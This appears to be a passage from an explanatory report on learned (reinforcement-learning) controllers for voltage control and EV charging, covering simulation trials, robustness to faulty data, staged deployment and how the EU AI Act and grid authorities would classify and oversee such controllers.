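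*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* calls the test setting a real operational environment, which is true of the data and the computers. But the commercial software used to train the controllers also calculated the results of their actions, so the tests provide little evidence of how the grid would respond to a controller acting alone.

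AI control is further from deployment in distribution grids. NS Energy, a trade publication, reports that a German utility, Stadtwerk am See, and its research partners developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage networks. They used measurements from a real industrial estate but only simulated the control. The main obstacle was that operators often know very little about the state of individual lines.

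The learned charging controllers from Ghent, the hospital car park and the 600-port district have also run only on simulated chargers, so none has advised an operator or controlled real chargers on its own. By contrast, the MPC system at Caltech controls the charging of real cars.

### Why grids are a bad place to learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning controller has to try commands before it knows what they do. Gao and Yu (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment*, built a simulator that researchers can treat as a live network. It includes three standard test feeders, the largest with 8,500 buses. Every half hour, the controller sets the tap-changing transformers and switches capacitors on or off. Researchers first train a controller on data recorded under the standard control rules. Then they connect it to the simulated feeder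 and count every violation, including those made while it is still learning.

SAC and DQN both did worse than the standard rules at first and overtook them after about 500 steps, which would take more than ten days on a real feeder. Both caused large voltage violations during a long early period. Some violations continued after that because the reward also favored low line losses, which can conflict with keeping voltages near normal.

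The ten days partly reflect DQN's exploration schedule, which started with every command chosen at random and reduced the random share to 2 percent over the first 500 steps. A shorter random phase would disturb customers less, but the controller would also learn less about commands that the standard rules never give.

Training in a simulator avoids this problem, but Gao and Yu say most utilities don't have accurate values for basic line properties, such as impedance. Few have smart meters everywhere, and the readings often arrive only at the end of the day. Training on past records has the weakness the cooling team discovered, since records of a system run by a fixed rule contain little about any other behaviour.

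BCOOLER got around this by exploring cautiously on the real plant. It experimented on 5 percent of its steps, or about 14 times on a day when it was in control, and stayed within the 59 constraints on its settings. The risk was acceptable because a poor choice wasted only a little energy for five minutes. The same kind of mistake on a feeder can immediately push customers' voltages out of range. An engineer could limit the experiments to commands that a safety filter allows, but the filter's model would need the same line data that the utility lacks.

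### When the data are wrong or conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it operates in. It can arise when drivers change their habits, equipment ages, or operators rearrange networks. Wrong or late measurements cause a related problem, even when the conditions stay the same.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the second problem at the 20-port site by corrupting the data that TC-CPL received, without retraining it. The table shows results without a safety filter, averaged over five trained controllers and 100 days.

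| Data the controller received | Days with an overload | Worst overload | Change in mean satisfaction (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.6% | 0.5 kW | – |
| Port data 15 minutes late | 22.6% | 7.2 kW | +0.2 |
| Each port shown as empty 10% of the time | 13.8% | 9.6 kW | +0.2 |
| "Charging" and "full" swapped 10% of the time | 13.4% | 8.5 kW | +0.2 |
| Household load 15 minutes old | 6.4% | 3.4 kW | +0.1 |
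| Household load 20% too low | 4.4% | 1.7 kW | +0.6 |
| Household load 20% too high | 0% | 0 kW | −0.9 |

Late port data did the most harm because TC-CPL adjusts Round-Robin's commands only for ports where its data show a car charging. When the data are late, a car that has just arrived doesn't appear in them, so it gets Round-Robin's command unchanged, which doesn't account for the transformer's limit. Even so, the average overload was less than a tenth of what Round-Robin causes on its own.

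With every fault that caused more overloads, cars left with slightly more charge than before, so drivers wouldn't have complained. An operator who judged the controller by its service to drivers would have thought it had improved slightly. To notice the fault, the operator would need a separate meter on the transformer or a check on the age of each reading.

The test may also have been too easy, because Round-Robin still received the correct port data. On a real site, both would probably receive the same wrong data. The researchers didn't repeat the test on the 600-port district.

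*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports more reassuring results for transmission grids. Researchers from New Mexico State University and the grid operator ISO New England trained DDPG controllers on a 200-bus model in which the impedance of every line was wrong by up to 20 percent, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still fixed voltage violations almost as well as possible, though the errors affected how well they reduced losses.

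A likely reason for the difference is that these controllers still received accurate voltage measurements. If a command has slightly less effect than it did in training, the voltage may still end up within the allowed band, and if it doesn't, the controller can correct it again. This feedback can make up for a wrong model only if the measurements are accurate.

Shi and colleagues also trained a SAC controller on a model of the New England grid with 20 combinations of one or two failed lines, then tested it on ten new combinations. It fixed every violation with a single command in all 5,000 test scenarios, but these covered only the ten new combinations. If those ten were a random sample, the controller could still fail on up to 26 percent of combinations, at the 95 percent confidence level. Despite the paper's title, these tests were also simulations, and Shi and colleagues describe practical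 deployment in power systems as still at an early stage.

### A staged path to live control

An operator can reduce risk by giving a controller more authority in stages. Each stage provides a different kind of evidence, but none provides much about rare failures. If a controller runs for $n$ independent days without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per day, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that a serious failure at one site happens less than once in ten years would therefore take about 30 years of operation without one.

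**Replay** runs the controller on past records. This works well for charging, because drivers mostly arrive and leave at the same times whatever the charger does, and the resulting battery levels can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Voltage control needs a power-flow program to calculate the effect of each command, as in Jiangsu. A year of records has only about a 10 percent chance of containing an event that happens once in ten years. Engineers can add such events by hand, along with late data and frozen sensors, but only the ones they think of. These tests show how the controller responds to the added events, but not how often such events occur.

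In **shadow operation**, the controller receives live data and proposes commands while the existing controller stays in charge. This is a good test of the data links and software. It would probably have exposed the conflicting constraints at the cooling plants, and it can reveal invalid commands that occur about once a day, as they did in Jiangsu. But 90 days without an unsafe proposal would still be consistent with a true rate of one day in 30 with an unsafe proposal.

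Shadow operation can't reveal an oscillation, because the new controller's commands never affect the grid. It also tests the new controller only in situations that arise under the old one. Suppose the new controller would postpone most charging until after midnight. In shadow operation, the old controller has already charged the cars by then, so the test doesn't show how the new controller would handle the many half-charged cars that its delay would have left.

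With **limited authority**, the controller acts on real equipment for the first time, perhaps at one site or on alternate days, with automatic fallback to the old rules. The cooling trials were at this stage. Closed-loop stability is easier to test here than rare failures. An engineer can change the voltage slightly and watch whether the swings die out. This takes seconds or minutes, and the engineer can repeat it at different times of day and after the network changes. But a three-month trial on alternate days has only about 45 days of learned control. Even if nothing goes wrong on those days, the true failure rate could be as high as one day in 15.

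The form of the limit also matters. In the 600-port district, TC-CPL could make only small changes to the old rule's commands, so it was unable to prevent overloads that the old rule caused. Limiting the number of chargers or the total load instead would avoid this problem.

**Wider authority** produces experience much faster. A thousand sites running for 30 days without a failure provide 30,000 site-days. If the sites were independent, that would put the failure rate below about one per 10,000 site-days. They aren't independent, because they run the same software and may all be hit by the same storm, price change or faulty update. For a failure that would affect every site at once, the evidence is closer to 30 days than to 30,000.

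Some dangers exist only at this stage, such as price swings that a very large fleet could cause. An operator can add sites in steps, limit how quickly the whole fleet can change its load, and check after each step whether prices or voltages have begun to change with the fleet's load. It should also simulate the next step with a market model in which the fleet's own demand changes the price.

Retraining weakens the evidence from every stage, because the new network may behave differently from the one that was tested. The 2025 paper from East China recommends updating a controller's training daily, and BCOOLER did so. BCOOLER's developers combined their tests of known physical relationships into a single score and relied mainly on it when deciding whether to install a new model. A charging operator could score each new network in the same way, using a fixed set of difficult days and faulty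 inputs. Months of earlier operation would still be good evidence about the sensors, data links and fallback, which don't change with the network.

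## How the EU AI Act and grid authorities treat a learned controller

A learned grid controller may soon need more than successful trials before it can enter service in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on *high-risk* systems. One high-risk category in Annex III, as reproduced on the legal website Springlex, covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. Whether these duties apply to a charging or voltage controller depends mostly on what counts as a safety component.

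### What counts as a safety component

Recital 55, as reproduced by DATUREX, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because the computers would run without it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties.

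The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

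A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by calling a dangerous system an optimiser. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The European Commission counts this software as a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

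That example comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, published in May 2026. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also limits the high-risk category for infrastructure to systems used by organisations that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive on essential services.

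Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, argues in *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) that this condition goes beyond what the Act plainly says, and that many utilities had not yet been designated. If the condition remains, the same voltage controller could be high-risk at one utility but not at a neighbouring one. The supplier might not know which applies, because operators needn't disclose their designation, according to McCann FitzGerald.

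The duties for the electricity category apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later units of the same model. A manufacturer that lawfully installs one learned voltage controller in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that model for years. It isn't clear whether retraining the neural network counts as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

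### Three controllers under the Act

An aggregator's charging scheduler, which moves charging to cheap hours across many customers' cars, is probably not high-risk, because its purpose is to save money. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the draft guidelines exclude even a forecast of grid imbalances from the high-risk category. Errors in the forecast could affect grid stability, but the link to any harm is too indirect.

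The argument is weaker for a very large fleet. A forecast only informs people, but a scheduler switches the load itself. A fault in a scheduler that controls several hundred thousand chargers could disturb the whole grid. A blackout would endanger health and safety, so the reasoning about the gas appliance could apply here. The Act gives no fleet size above which it would. At a single site, the worst result might be a damaged transformer. The general definition covers danger to property, but the exception that brings optimisers back in mentions only health and safety, so a small scheduler is probably still excluded.

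The wording is a much better fit for a controller that keeps a transformer within its rating, because that controller's purpose is to prevent damage to equipment. TC-CPL, the controller for the 600-port district, follows a purchased power profile and also learns to avoid overload. The optimisation exclusion covers only systems used *solely* for non-safety purposes, so TC-CPL couldn't rely on it.

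The charging controller may still count as a safety component even if a fuse protects the transformer, because a fuse doesn't prevent the slow ageing that mild overloads cause. The draft guidelines exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because other safety systems keep working independently, but that tool only predicts when maintenance is needed, while the charging controller sets the load.

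A fixed safety filter provides a better argument because the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover rules written entirely by people. The headroom correction, which scales charging down to what the transformer can carry, is such a rule. With this filter in place, the safety component is no longer AI, and a fault in the learned scheduler can't overload the transformer as long as the load readings are accurate. The law therefore gives operators a reason to choose the design that is also easiest to check. A learned filter, such as the one Bi and colleagues built for disconnecting customers after a fault, wouldn't have this advantage.

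The learned voltage controller is the hardest to classify. Its failure can be dangerous because oscillating or excessive voltage can damage customers' equipment and disconnect generators. The Commission's closest example is a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, which counts as high-risk, while a traffic analysis tool that triggers no changes does not.

A learned voltage controller seems better classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act, at least where the network operator is a critical entity, because the Act's definition of a safety component covers components whose failure is dangerous. Recital 55 supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components as ones the infrastructure can function without, and a feeder with a lot of solar power can't function properly without voltage control, so the controller would count as part of the grid's normal operation.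 However, the Act's definition doesn't include that condition.

Software that only advises control-room staff may or may not count as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but a nearly identical detector is excluded when a human operator checks its findings. Yet under the same guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). An engineer would probably struggle to apply both examples consistently to the voltage software in Jiangsu, which proposed generator settings every five minutes.

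A learner that only adjusts the slopes of conventional voltage controllers would still fall into the category, even though those controllers issue the commands. McCann FitzGerald list six functions that bring AI into the category, and one of them is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

### What a high-risk controller has to satisfy

The *provider*, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must do most of the work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the provider must document the system, assess whether it complies, and register it before putting it into service. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. A utility that trains its own voltage controller would have both sets of duties.

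| Requirement | What the Act requires | For voltage control every six seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, reduce and test for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Cover oscillation, late measurements and changes to the network's layout |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record relevant events automatically | Store up to 14,400 decisions a day for each controller |
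| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it safely | Work without anyone reviewing each command |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Perform consistently and withstand errors and faults | Stay stable when line data are wrong or measurements are late |

Logging is easy because even a feeder with 33 controllers would produce fewer than half a million records a day, which an ordinary computer can store.

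Human oversight is probably the hardest requirement to meet for a controller this fast. If the controller's response is too steep, the voltage can leave its limits within 18 seconds, so an operator would hardly have time to notice the alarm, let alone work out its cause.

Article 14 calls for human oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy, including a way to halt it in a safe state, but it doesn't require a person to approve every command. For a fast controller, people would have to do most of this work in advance, by limiting the slopes of its response and deciding what will trigger an automatic fallback. Turning off the inverters' voltage support isn't always safe, so the stop button and the automatic fallback should both switch the inverters to a conventional response curve that engineers have already checked for stability.

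Robustness is difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody has defined what counts as passing. Feeding a controller late or wrong data, as Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues did with TC-CPL, is the kind of test Article 15 calls for, but the Act doesn't set an acceptable number of overloads. Official European standards could supply such details, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one standard had appeared by October 2026, on quality management.

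Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider defined and documented in advance. To avoid one, a provider that retrains a controller every night would have to specify beforehand how far the controller's behaviour may change. This is easy for a controller with built-in slope limits but hard for an ordinary neural network.

### Advice from grid and security authorities

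The grid and security authorities have mostly issued advice. In North America, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which is not binding, unlike its reliability standards. The American Public Power Association quotes the paper on the growing complexity of the bulk power system, which is one reason for the interest in such tools.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes a cautious role for machine learning, which is to give control-room staff information and recommendations so that they can decide faster. A controller that changes voltages every few seconds without human approval goes well beyond that role.

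On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI in the systems that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, but it doesn't depend on a high-risk classification, so it is relevant to a cost-saving scheduler as well as a voltage controller. The risks that CISA names include models that drift over time, which is close to distribution shift, and AI that bypasses a safety process. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the recommended measures include continuous testing, human oversight and incident response plans.

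In May 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, but does not add to energy companies' existing legal and licence obligations.

An operator could follow all of this advice and still install a controller that oscillates. Good governance makes testing for oscillation more likely, but it doesn't replace a slope limit or a test on the real feeder.

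### Test environments and mandatory reporting

The 2026 changes require every EU country to have at least one AI *regulatory sandbox* running by 2 August 2027. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan can include supervised real-world tests. Article 60 also allows real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months.

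Six months is long enough to find data faults and badly tuned controllers, but too short to show that serious failures are rare, so these tests can't replace expanding a controller's authority in stages.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Transformer loading suits this condition better than voltage control, because reversing a voltage command doesn't repair equipment that the voltage has already damaged.

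A sandbox would be most useful for tests that no company can run alone, such as checking whether two suppliers' voltage controllers oscillate together on one feeder or whether rival charging fleets amplify each other's price swings. A regulator could test these systems together in a shared simulator without making the companies reveal their software to each other.

The same problem is the argument for mandatory reporting. If grid planners had known how Virginia's data centres counted voltage dips, and how many sites used the same rule, they could have simulated the 2024 disconnection beforehand. To do the same for charging fleets, they would need to know how much load each controller can move, which signals it responds to and how fast.

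The AI Act won't provide much of this information. Schedulers are probably outside the high-risk category, and Modulos notes that infrastructure systems go only into national registers. The duty to report serious incidents covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which might not include a blackout that ends after 16 hours. Deaths or serious damage to property would still trigger a report. An oscillation that a fallback stopped in time would probably not count, even though other operators could learn a lot from it.

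### Do existing rules already cover this?

One objection to separate AI rules is that they could add paperwork without making the grid safer, because operators must already keep the grid within its limits, whatever software they use. NERC's standards require transmission operators to maintain reliability. FEDIL's *List of sectors, subsectors & type of entities* (2023) also includes operators of recharging points among the sectors covered by NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The European Commission's *Network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024) adds binding rules for the electricity sector.

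This objection is strong for transmission operators, which have clear duties and staff who watch the grid around the clock, but weaker for local networks and charging fleets. NERC's standards mostly apply to equipment at 100 kV and above, far above the voltage of a street transformer. The European cybersecurity rules cover a different risk, since a controller can be secure against hackers and still have a slope that makes the voltage oscillate. A rule that penalizes an operator after an overload also provides no evidence beforehand that a new controller is safe.

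The objection that AI is a poor trigger for new duties is correct, because simple timers can synchronise charging too. Britain's random-delay rule applies to smart chargers whatever software they run. Reporting and testing rules could do the same, with thresholds for how many megawatts a controller can move and how quickly. A 3,000 MW fleet following a hand-written price rule would then have to report, but a 20-port car park controlled by a neural network would not.
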